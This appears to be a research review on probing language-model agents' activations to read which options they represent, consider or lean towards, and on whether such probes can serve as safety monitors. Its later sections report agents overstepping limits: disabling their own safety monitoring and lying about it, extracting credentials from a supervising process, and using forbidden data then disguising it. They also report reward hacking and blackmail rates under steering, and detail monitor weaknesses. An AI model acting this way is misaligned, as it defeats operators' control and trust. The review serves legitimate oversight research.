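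They forced the model to follow the need probe by making it start a tool call when the probe predicted that one was needed and preventing a call otherwise. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the mismatch from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. Because the model has to follow the probe, the remaining mismatch is the probe's error rate on new questions.

In another test, the researchers asked each model to write "yes" or "no" to whether it needed a tool, before it answered the question itself. These written judgements were poor, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote "no" for every factual question. But on arithmetic, the models contradicted what they had written in only 2–20% of cases. The written answer thus influenced the action more than the more accurate information in the activations did. The method used with When2Tool also relies on the influence of written text, since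 it reads the activations but changes the behaviour by writing a sentence.

### Maps, plans and the next move

In a grid world, researchers know every wall and every best move, so they can compare in more detail what an agent represents with what it does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies GPT-OSS-20B as it navigates to a goal in grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model receives the whole grid as text and picks one move at a time.

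The researchers recorded activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, before any reasoning. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Applying the probe to every square produces a map. A small nonlinear network got up to 76% of the squares right, and a linear probe got 39% in the same setting. The maps were blurred, with several neighbouring squares marked as the goal, but the probe's best guess at the goal's position was on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids.

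The probe recovered little detail about the walls, which determine the possible moves. The activations at these tokens therefore seem to carry more information about where the agent is and where it has to go than about which moves are open to it. The details of the walls may be in the activations at the grid tokens, which this probe did not read.

On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, 57.9% would have been optimal on the decoded one, which suggests that some of the agent's errors come from an inaccurate internal map. But in nearly every condition, the agent's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, so it was probably using information the probe missed. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, though more candidates also make it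 easier for any move to count as optimal.

As the model reasons, the accuracy of the maps decoded from its activations falls from 75% to about 60% just before it answers. To see how plans change, the researchers trained a decoder to output the next ten moves at once, so that it could not work out later moves from earlier ones. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. For longer sequences, the decoder did better before the reasoning, when it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. That 7.3% is only about 22 of the 300 test walks, so the reversal depends on few cases, but it fits the decline in map accuracy. The reasoning seems to replace a rough picture of the surroundings and the route with a sharper representation of the next step.

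### How a choice forms during the reasoning

Measurements taken before and after the reasoning don't show when during it the choice was made. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* follows the same model through its reasoning in a 9-by-9 grid, where it has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers cut off the reasoning at up to 80 places per decision, usually 20 tokens apart. At each cut they appended text that forces an immediate answer and compared the model's scores for "left", "right", "up" and "down". They did this for 1,276 decisions, whose reasoning had a median length of 1,480 tokens.

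The probability of the move the model eventually made averaged 0.35 at cuts in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 at cuts in the last quarter. The rise was almost the same when the researchers counted only cuts before the text first mentioned a move as a candidate, so the model was not just repeating a word it had already written. Part of the early figure comes from a bias towards "right". With no reasoning, the eventual move had a probability of 0.66 when it was "right" and 0.14 when it was "up" or "down".

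The researchers define commitment as the first cut after which the preferred move never changes. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning, after the preferred move had changed six times on average. In 753 decisions, they also found a sentence in which the model settled on its move in writing. In all but one of these, the forced choice had stabilised before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

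A monitor could not use this lead directly, because commitment can be identified only in hindsight. Even when the preferred move had a probability above 0.9, the preference later changed 8.9% of the time. The 523-token figure also depends on a demanding definition of written commitment, which excludes any sentence after which the model mentions another move. The text usually named a candidate move well before the choice settled. The median first mention came 30% of the way through, and only 37% of decisions settled before any mention. The six changes of preference are some of the best evidence that a language-model agent considers options in the strict sense, since the model prefers several moves in turn before settling on one.

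The average curve does not show how sudden each change is. If the model jumped from uncertainty to certainty at a different point in every decision, the average would still rise smoothly, much as averaged recordings from monkeys can seem to show two plans at once when the two never occur together. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied a similar cutting method to mathematics, logic and science questions and found sharp jumps. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise in confidence after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. However, they kept only questions on which reasoning greatly raised the model's confidence in the correct answer, which favours large jumps. In the grid world, six changes of preference per decision are hard to reconcile with a single jump.

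### Knowing that a move is blocked

In the same study, GPT-OSS-20B made three moves into walls that it could correctly report. When the researchers asked it about the walls, they gave it the same grid and varying amounts of its original reasoning, without the final move. If the model represented the wall while it was choosing, its information about which moves were possible did not govern its choice.

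The sample is small and comes from 13 decisions that the researchers picked mainly for their errors. Asking the model about the wall may also have led it to work out the answer. In 15 other situations, the model's answers about neighbouring walls were always right, while readings from the original activations were right 73–100% of the time, depending on the direction. So the model may have represented the wall less clearly when it chose than when it answered.

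A larger comparison supports the same conclusion as the three cases. Throughout the reasoning, the researchers asked six questions about the current state, four about neighbouring walls and two about the key and the door. Only 14 of the 682 changes in the preferred move coincided with a change in whether any of these answers was correct. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. New mistakes about its surroundings therefore rarely caused the model to change its preference.

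To put a number on such failures, the researchers define the belief-action gap. It is the value the agent gives up by its actual move, compared with the best single move given what it appears to believe:

$$R = \max_{a'} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the probability that the probes assign to each possible state $s$ (the agent's position, the key and the door). $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to from $s$, and $g$ is the value of that state to the agent, which the researchers infer from its choices. In their constructed example, the agent moves right, which is worth 2.47 on average over the positions it might be in. Moving up would be worth 3.95, so the gap is 1.48.

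Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer without reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. The probe's accuracy for the agent's exact position also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%, compared with 2.6% for guessing. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes the action more consistent with the agent's beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

Part of the fall in the gap may come from the probes' uncertainty about position. If the probes spread their probability over many positions, the four moves have similar average values, so even the worst move is only slightly worse than the best. When the researchers instead compared the chosen move with the best move in each possible position and then averaged the losses, the average fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. The inferred values are also uncertain. In states held out from the fitting, these values predicted 45.2%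 of the moves made after reasoning but only 29.2% of those made without it, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

### Editing the text and editing the activations

The same study compares two ways of changing the agent's choice. To test the influence of the text, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. Across 396 pairs, the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning had an average probability of 0.60–0.67, depending on how much reasoning they copied, while the move from the decision that supplied the prompt had 0.13–0.17. The model thus tended to follow reasoning about a different situation even though the correct grid was in its prompt.

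They also inserted a single sentence in which the model appears to check the grid again and declares its second choice correct. They worked on the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far.

| Edit | Forced choices that moved to the intended action |
|---|---|
| Sentence for the second choice, eventual move below 0.7 | 100% |
| Same sentence, eventual move at 0.95 or above | 62.5% |
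| Push along a direction associated with the intended action | 3.6% |
| Random push of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replacing a small part of the activations with that from another run | 0% |
| Replacing all activations of the 12 tokens at one layer | 20.8% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases, so the effect of the inserted sentence comes mainly from its content.

Text can influence a transformer only through activations, so these figures do not show that the text rather than the activations governs the action. The inserted sentence creates new activations in every layer, and later tokens can draw on all of them. The activation edits changed one layer at a few tokens and left the grid and the rest of the reasoning intact, so the network could recover the original choice from what remained. The sentence also states the answer outright, which makes it a much stronger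 intervention than an edit along one direction.

The earlier grid study supports this explanation. Its researchers moved the agent or the goal to another square, so that a different move became correct, and copied activations between the two versions. Copying them at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the grid's tokens. When they copied activations at all layers together, the move always changed. The information that determines the move therefore passes through the activations at these tokens, but editing one layer is not enough to replace it.

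The reading that worked well at the 12 tokens predicted how settled the choice was, but the researchers tried to change the direction there. A representation that the choice is nearly settled need not include the direction, so this may have been a poor test. The researchers acknowledge that they had no edit known to work in this task, and that their failures do not prove that the network does not use the information.

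### Why tool decisions seem to settle earlier

The tool decisions that Esakkiraja and colleagues studied were readable much earlier than the moves in the grid world. Some of this difference comes from how researchers measure a decision. A trained probe can predict a model's eventual action from information the model has not yet turned into a preference, whereas a forced choice shows what the model would answer if it had to stop at that point.

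*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) shows that a model can represent parts of a calculation well before its answer settles. In models that write out their calculations, probes could read the carried digits at the prompt, during the reasoning and at the answer. But the answer the models would have given if stopped kept changing, and it usually became reliably correct only near the end. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) avoids ambiguity about when a choice has settled by first defining commitment through the model's own probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The probe then only has to recover that quantity.

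The contrast remains when both results come from probes. Before the reasoning, the plan decoder identified which of four moves came next 41.5% of the time, well above guessing but far below the near-certainty of the tool probes. The choice of model does not explain the contrast either, because Esakkiraja and colleagues report in an appendix that tool decisions are also readable before the reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B, the model used in both grid studies. The early readings agreed with those at the end of the reasoning less often in GPT-OSS-20B than in their two main models, so it may revise more of its decisions.

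One explanation is that calling a tool is a yes-or-no choice with a strong default, the tendency to call tools that Gong and colleagues traced to the format template. A probe can detect this tendency before the model has worked anything out. No comparable habit can pick the correct direction in a maze, although the bias towards "right" shows that weaker habits exist there too.

But the number of alternatives cannot be the whole explanation, because the yes-or-no decision in Mendi and Bent's group conversations became clearly readable only after the reasoning. Difficulty seems a better explanation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Probes could read the final answer far earlier on easy recall questions than on hard science questions that take several steps. Stopping the reasoning when a probe was confident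 saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. The grid world shows a similar pattern if longer reasoning is a sign of a harder decision. The median commitment came 32% of the way through the reasoning in the quarter of decisions with the shortest reasoning, and 60% of the way through in the quarter with the longest.

Scalena and colleagues found that when a model settles on its answer depends more on the model's family than on the difficulty of the question. On the same four sets of questions, GPT-OSS-20B settled after 43–68% of its reasoning and Gemma 4 after 13–23%. But they had removed every question that a model answered correctly without reasoning, which excluded the easiest cases, where models would decide earliest. Difficulty could therefore still have a large effect over a wider range of tasks. The median of 49% in the grid world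 falls within their range for GPT-OSS-20B.

The remaining difference is where researchers made their edits. Gong and colleagues added their tool-call vector at the last token of the prompt, where an edit only has to make one token more likely. Esakkiraja and colleagues applied theirs throughout the reasoning, so it could also act by changing the reasoning text. The grid-world edit covered 12 tokens at one layer, and several tokens of fixed text came between those tokens and the answer.

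Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would separate these explanations. It would test one model on both tasks, cutting off its reasoning at regular intervals and applying the same kinds of edit at the same places. Some of the tool requests would have to be hard, so that the model must combine several facts to find out whether a tool can help. If the decision settled late in those cases, difficulty would be the main factor, and the early tool decisions would be a feature of easy requests.

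### What to read, and at which point

In the grid world, activations before the reasoning carried more information about the surroundings and about moves several steps ahead, while those just before the answer mostly carried the next move. A probe for represented options would therefore probably do better at the end of the prompt than right before a tool call, where a probe for the chosen action does best. The evidence is indirect, because neither grid study trained a probe to read which moves were possible throughout the grid.

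During the reasoning, the text is a good source of considered options. In the grid world, a candidate usually appeared in the text before the choice settled. If the sales agent's reasoning mentions the administrator's password as a possible way forward, a monitor reading the text may detect the log-in option while the choice is still open. Scalena and colleagues also found that when they sampled several GPT-OSS-20B solutions to the same mathematics problem, the candidate answers the model temporarily favoured overlapped heavily across solutions. A monitor could therefore learn something about the options at a given step by sampling the reasoning more than once.

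A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether its choice is still open. After the point of commitment, models often continued to hedge and recheck, but this rarely affected the answer. Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they altered numbers before the commitment point and stopped the reasoning there, and in 95% when they altered only numbers after it. If the sales agent writes late in its reasoning that it should perhaps ask a supervisor first, that sentence may not affect what it does next.

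Cutting off the reasoning dozens of times per decision takes too much compute for routine use, so Scalena and colleagues trained a small probe to detect from the activations whether the model has no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. On mathematics problems, the probe marked an answer as final too early in 6% of GPT-OSS-20B's solutions and never missed a final answer. With Gemma 4, it was too early in 16% and missed 25%. The probe detects that the model has settled on an answer, but the text or a second probe would be needed to identify that answer.

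The grid study measured the benefit of combining sources. The researchers tried to predict when the agent, currently favouring a good move, would switch to a bad one within the next three sentences, which happened at 6.6% of the points they tested. A predictor that used the forced choices and the progress of the reasoning reached an average precision of 0.273, and adding the model's answers about its surroundings raised this to 0.334. Both are far better than the 0.066 expected by chance, but both would still produce many false alarms.

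## Whether reading options helps a monitor catch dangerous actions

A monitor that reads the sales agent's options could warn the operator at three stages. If the agent represents the log-in as possible, the operator can change the password, which removes the option whether or not the agent would have used it. If the agent is comparing the log-in with other actions, someone can read through its recent steps. If the agent is leaning towards the log-in as its likely next action, the operator can block the command. Earlier warnings leave more time to respond, but more of them concern options that the agent would never have taken.

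A simpler monitor inspects each complete command just before it runs, so it doesn't have to predict anything. Reading options is therefore most useful when no single command looks harmful. Opening a configuration file, testing a connection and running a query are all routine for the sales agent, but together they could amount to a break-in.

### Four kinds of dangerous option

| Kind of option | Represented | Considered | Leaning towards it | Published tests on activations |
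|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky tool call | The shell can delete a table | Deleting the table or renaming it | A delete command is likely next | Probes tested on held-out steps |
| Escalation to a human or authority | The agent can email a supervisor | Asking or carrying on alone | An email is likely next | Apparently none |
| Self-modification | The agent can edit its own configuration | Editing it or working within it | An edit is likely next | Apparently none |
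| Acquiring access or resources | The password opens the server | Logging in or requesting access | A log-in is likely next | Readings from individual episodes |

Researchers have trained and tested a probe specifically to catch risky tool calls. There seems to be no published probe for the other three kinds, although AI companies may use some that they have not described.

Operators often want an agent to escalate, so a monitor might instead look for an agent that no longer represents asking a human as an option. The When2Call benchmark contains suitable examples, but the probes that Esakkiraja and colleagues trained on it did not separate questions to the user from other replies without a tool call. An agent can also escalate without authority, for example by reporting its employer to the police on weak evidence, and a probe would have to distinguish this from asking a supervisor a question.

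Self-modification includes changes to the agent's supervision. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied doing it.

### Probes for risky tool calls

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained one probe to predict whether an agent's next step needs a tool, and another to predict whether the tool call's risk is low, medium or high. They averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before the action, converted the average into sparse features at several layers, and fit a linear classifier to these features. Low-risk calls mostly look something up. Medium-risk calls create or write something within limits, and high-risk calls log in, send messages outside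 or run dangerous commands.

The risk probe was right for 90.3% of tool calls with GPT-OSS-20B and 88.5% with Gemma 3 27B, barely better than the 88.8% and 86.7% it would have scored by always answering "low". With GPT-OSS-20B, the probe found 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and wrongly marked 20 of the other 918 as high-risk. With Gemma, it found 61 of 89 and wrongly marked 30 of 915. About seven in ten high-risk alarms were therefore correct, but only because 7–9% of the calls in the test were high-risk. If one call in 10,000 were high-risk, the GPT-OSS probe's error rates would produce about 300 false alarms for each correct one.

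The labels limit what this probe can show about options. Tatsat and Shater used keywords to assign a risk level to the action that the dataset records as correct. The probe therefore learned what kind of action a situation calls for, which may differ from what the model is about to do. All five top features they list for Gemma concern passwords, accounts or logging in, and an innocent request to reset a password would probably activate them too. A probe on the raw activations predicted better, but they prefer the sparse features because an operator can see which features triggered an alarm.

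Their other probe detects when an agent fails to call a tool it needs, a danger that a search for risky commands would miss. When they replayed 760 episodes, GPT-OSS-20B failed to call a tool at about a third of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged roughly three-quarters of these failures. An agent might, for example, fail to make a backup before changing a database.

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) instead uses a separate detector for each kind of tool misuse. Each detector uses a small set of neurons, and its alarm threshold is set using prompts that were not in its training data. Separate detectors for the four kinds of dangerous option would let an operator set a low threshold for deleting data and a high one for sending email.

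An agent disposed to misbehave still needs an opportunity. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, studied this with ALFWorld, a text-based household game. They added actions that let the agent score without doing its task, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming to have finished. They fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model on different mixtures of harmless and cheating examples, and trained a monitor to distinguish the activations of the version trained only on harmless examples from those of the version trained only on cheating ones.

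The purely cheating version had the highest average reading, 0.966, but chose the easy grader in 1.0% of its steps. A version trained on a mixture averaged 0.894 and chose the easy grader in 22.5% of steps. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a high reading indicates a tendency, and that a monitor should combine it with the model's uncertainty and facts about the situation, including whether a cheat is available.

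Their predictions only partly support this. For undesirable next actions in general, adding uncertainty and context to the activation reading raised the AUROC from 0.565 to 0.667. For explicit cheats, the addition did not help, and the AUROC was 0.769 for the reading alone and 0.756 for the combination. About three-quarters of the explicit cheats came from the mixture-trained version, so a classifier that only recognised this version would have scored about 0.84. The monitor had some success within that version, where the best AUROC for activations alone was 0.834, but this result comes from one of several settings and is based on only 39 cheats. Flagging the 20% of all steps with the highest risk scores from activations alone caught 68% of the cheats, and about one flag in twelve was correct.

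In a game, the monitor can get the list of available cheats from the game. Nobody has such a list for an agent with a shell, so a probe for the options the agent represents would have to supply one.

### Readings from real destructive actions

The best evidence from agents at work comes from Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The company examined training runs and its staff's coding sessions with early versions of the model. For the training runs, it chose sparse features in advance for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. An automated pipeline flagged a transcript if a feature's highest value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying remaining groups.

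In one flagged run, the model could not complete a browser task with the tools it had, so it opened the application finder and used it to run shell commands. Features that Anthropic labels "security bypass" and "snooping and stealthy investigation" were active both while the model considered this plan and while it carried it out. This is close to reading an option the model was considering, though the features show the kind of plan and not the specific command the model had in mind.

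A coding session is the closest parallel to the sales agent's log-in. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model had no signing credentials. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from the memory of its supervising process. A feature for security risks activated when the model first inspected running processes, and grew stronger during the memory scan. An alarm at the first inspection would have come several actions before the attempt to extract tokens. Someone reading the log could have raised the alarm at the same moment, because the commands also showed the inspection.

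Another session shows how little warning a monitor can get when an option arises by accident. The model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search. Features for cheating and privileged information became active once the answer appeared, and the model then used the answer and disguised that it had. A monitor could have caught the disguise, but there was no option for it to detect before the search returned.

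Anthropic also tested the effects of weakening or strengthening such a feature. In the credential session, weakening the "unsafe and risky code" feature led the model to work by ordinary means without considering the search. Strengthening it also made the search less common, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the harmful action more common, and refusals replaced it only when the feature was strengthened further. A high reading on this feature is therefore a poor measure of whether the model is leaning toward the harmful act, since it can precede either the act or a refusal.

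Emotion directions looked more promising. Anthropic cut off real coding sessions just before a destructive action and let the model continue from there many times. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model stop to think less often and take more destructive actions, while steering towards frustration, paranoia or caution had the opposite effects. Without steering, positive emotions were on average more active before a destructive action than before a pause for thought, but this difference may still be too small to identify individual destructive actions.

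Such steering experiments need careful controls. Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted* describes an experiment in which a push towards desperation raised a model's rate of blackmail from about 5% to about 20%. A random push of the same size raised it to about 17%, as did a push along a direction for geography, so most of the effect came from disturbing the model at all. This explanation fits Anthropic's results less well, because steering towards positive and negative emotions moved the rate in opposite directions.

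Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out a tension in Anthropic's findings. Negative emotions seemed to protect against destructive actions, but desperation rose before the model cheated on tasks it could not solve. Peiris suggests that the emotion directions capture only part of what the model represents about its situation, such as how few courses of action remain or whether anyone is watching. If so, a monitor based on emotions could miss a model that calmly conceals something. Applying the emotion directions to the sessions in which the model concealed something would test this. Anthropic reports only sparse features and written descriptions for those sessions.

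Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, reports that internal readings again indicate the model is aware that a reckless or destructive action is transgressive while carrying it out. A reading at that point confirms what the command already shows. It could help an investigator judge whether the action was a mistake, but it comes too late for the operator to prevent the action.

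### Warnings several steps ahead

The longest lead times come from probes that predict whether an agent will fail at its task. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.989 for predicting three steps in advance that a Qwen2.5-7B agent would fail in ALFWorld. The AUROC stayed at 0.939 or higher after everything that tracked the step number was removed from the activations. On two new collections of runs, it was 0.88 to 0.91.

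In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs of two open models on real software problems and trained probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests a given number of steps later. For the model Laguna-XS.2, the AUROC was about 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.82 on the other for the current program, but about 0.55 and 0.65 for the program 25 steps later. The 25-step predictions are weak, and some may only reflect the current program, because runs had a median of 52 steps and only two edits, so the program may not have changed 25 steps later.

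Probes of this kind can also succeed by recognising hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate, without looking at the run, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC is 0.5. In general,

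$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $A_{\text{pool}}$ is the usual AUROC over all runs, $A_{\text{within}}$ compares only runs of the same task by the same model, $A_{\text{cross}}$ compares all other pairs, and $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model. In the collections they studied, $w$ was below 0.0007, so the usual AUROC contained almost no information about individual runs.

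Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then trained probes on runs that Silva and colleagues had published, to predict from the first ten turns or fewer whether a run would succeed. Among runs of the same task, the average AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For Laguna, the data ruled out a value above about 0.55. This makes task difficulty a serious alternative explanation for Silva and colleagues' longer forecasts. It does not refute their work, because they predicted the state of the program at particular steps rather than the final outcome. The goal-drift probes have not yet been tested in this way. They worked on types of task that were absent from their training, but a probe could recognise difficulty in new tasks too.

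Predicting failure may also get harder as agents improve. In runs by 17 models, predictors based on visible behaviour had a within-task AUROC of 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models also differed in other ways, so capability may not be the cause.

Predicting task failure is the wrong goal for a safety monitor, because an agent can complete its task by doing something dangerous. A sales agent that logs in with the administrator's password and finds the missing figure has succeeded, so even a perfect failure probe would not flag it.

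### How many alarms to expect

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a linear probe as a failure alarm for OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. When they covered part of the image with a black rectangle, the model's success rate in simulation fell from 57% to 17%. Within the failed runs, the probe separated the last 15 steps before a failure from the other steps with an AUROC of 0.972.

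They then set an alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the probe's scores on runs with unaltered images. The probe averaged 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some of these may have been justified, because the robot also failed in 43 of the 100 unaltered runs. But an operator who had to respond about three times per run would soon stop paying attention.

Dangerous actions are much rarer than dropped objects, which makes the problem worse. In an invented example, a company's agents take a million steps, consider a dangerous option in 1,000 of them, and take it 10 times. A probe flags 95% of those 1,000 steps and gives a false alarm at 1% of the others. It raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, and at most 10 of these 10,940 alarms precede a dangerous action. As a yes-or-no alarm, this probe has an AUROC of 0.97, about the same as the robot probe's.

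| False-alarm rate | Alarms in total | Real considerations | Alarms that precede the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,940 | 950 (9%) | At most 10 |
| 0.1% | 1,949 | 950 (49%) | At most 10 |
| 0.01% | 1,050 | 950 (90%) | At most 10 |

A more accurate probe removes the false alarms but doesn't change the last column. Even a perfect probe for considered options would raise 1,000 alarms, and in 990 of those cases the agent would take no dangerous action.

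A probe for leaning would target the 10 acts directly, but with the same error rates it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for 9 or 10 correct ones. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Researchers would need several hundred thousand harmless steps to measure a rate that low.

Real rates may well be similar to the one in the invented example. In an assessment that covers Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions, some involving disabled checks, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The 10 acts in the example correspond to a rate of 0.001%, a tenth of that limit.

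### Options that the agent considers and rejects

Considering a bad option is a normal part of acting carefully. If an agent notices the password, works out that it would open the server and decides that it has no right to use it, it has behaved better than an agent that never thought about using it. Anthropic's coding sessions support this. Mythos Preview was generally less likely to act destructively when it first stopped to deliberate, apparently because deliberation made the risks more prominent. A monitor that halted an agent whenever it considered a dangerous option would mostly halt careful agents.

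This objection is strong against automatic blocking, but weaker if an alarm only decides where to look more closely. In the invented example, the 10,940 alarms cover about 1% of the steps, so a second, more resource-intensive check has to read 99% fewer steps. Suppose this check sends human reviewers 90% of the alarms that precede a dangerous act and 2% of the other alarms. The reviewers would then receive about 230 cases, 8 or 9 of them followed by the act. That is a manageable number for a million steps, provided the two checks make different mistakes. If both respond to the word "password", the second check will send on far more than 2% of the false alarms.

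Rejected options also deserve some attention, because an agent that rejects the log-in once may accept it another time. In Anthropic's security incidents, one model broke off its attack but continued it in most re-runs. A reviewer could re-run the agent from the flagged step in a sealed copy of its environment and count how often it logs in. This would take far too many resources for a million steps but would be feasible for a few hundred.

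An alarm about an option can lead to a fix even if the agent is trustworthy. If fifty alarms come from agents that have read the same configuration file containing a password, the operator should remove the password. An ordinary program that scans files for secrets would find a plain password with less effort. A probe could still help when the danger comes from a combination, such as a harmless-looking token in one place and a server that accepts it in another.

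Evidence from another setting suggests that imperfect predictions are better for directing effort than for stopping agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded programming runs under a fixed token budget. Ranking tasks by difficulty and token use solved up to 3.5 times as many as working through them in order, while stopping runs that looked likely to fail brought no improvement. On the collection they examined most closely, stopping became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, and monitors applied early in a run reached 0.50 to 0.55. The distinction between directing effort and stopping agents also applies to safety, although these thresholds do not, because preventing one disaster can justify many needless interruptions. A probe that recognises situations containing a dangerous option can direct reviewers to them even if it cannot predict which agent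 will take the option.

### From staged cases to real ones

Real break-ins by agents are too rare to train a probe on, so researchers have to stage them. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, built detectors from staged data and tested how well they worked in other settings. One detector used the difference in activations between a normal model and a copy trained to misbehave. It separated the two models perfectly on held-out examples from the same dataset. But it did not react when the researchers forced the normal model to begin a harmful answer, or when a staged task pressured it to misbehave, because the detector had learned to recognise the corrupted copy rather than harmful behaviour.

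For another detector, Zenity Labs wrote the opening of a harmful answer to a medical, legal or security question and let the model continue. The detector, a probe on the model's activations, had to predict whether the model would carry on or correct itself. Always predicting a correction was right 76% of the time, and the probe did about five percentage points better. A probe on the same activations identified the subject of the question with an AUROC of 0.999. When the researchers trained the detector on one subject and tested it on another, it showed no benefit in five of six combinations. Zenity Labs concludes that each agent needs a detector built from its own records. The company sells such a service and so benefits from this conclusion, but the failures it cites are specific and other researchers could check them.

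The robot probe lost accuracy in a similar way. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.689, although the tasks and starting positions were the same. Tatsat and Shater's probe for tool need transferred better. On the Berkeley benchmark, which it had not seen in training, it was correct at 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS-20B and 77.7% for Gemma. Their risk probe transferred less well, partly because someone had to decide which of the benchmark's tools counted as risky.

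The model may also recognise staged cases of dangerous options as staged. In its automated audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs that the model recognised a test in 7.6% of turns, mostly without saying so. This unspoken recognition was particularly common in scenarios that involved a threat of shutdown or high-stakes autonomy. A researcher who wants examples of self-modification or of acquiring access would write similar scenarios. A probe trained on them might learn to detect tests, and then fail to flag the danger when an agent finds a password in real use.

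Training a model not to trigger a probe may make the probe unreliable. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it had found using features, but it never used the features as a direct training signal.

A good test for probes trained on staged cases would be to run them on the coding sessions that Anthropic cut short just before a destructive action, and on harmless sessions with the same files, tools and permissions. Researchers would need to report how many steps before the action each probe raised an alarm, and how many alarms it raised per thousand steps of ordinary work.
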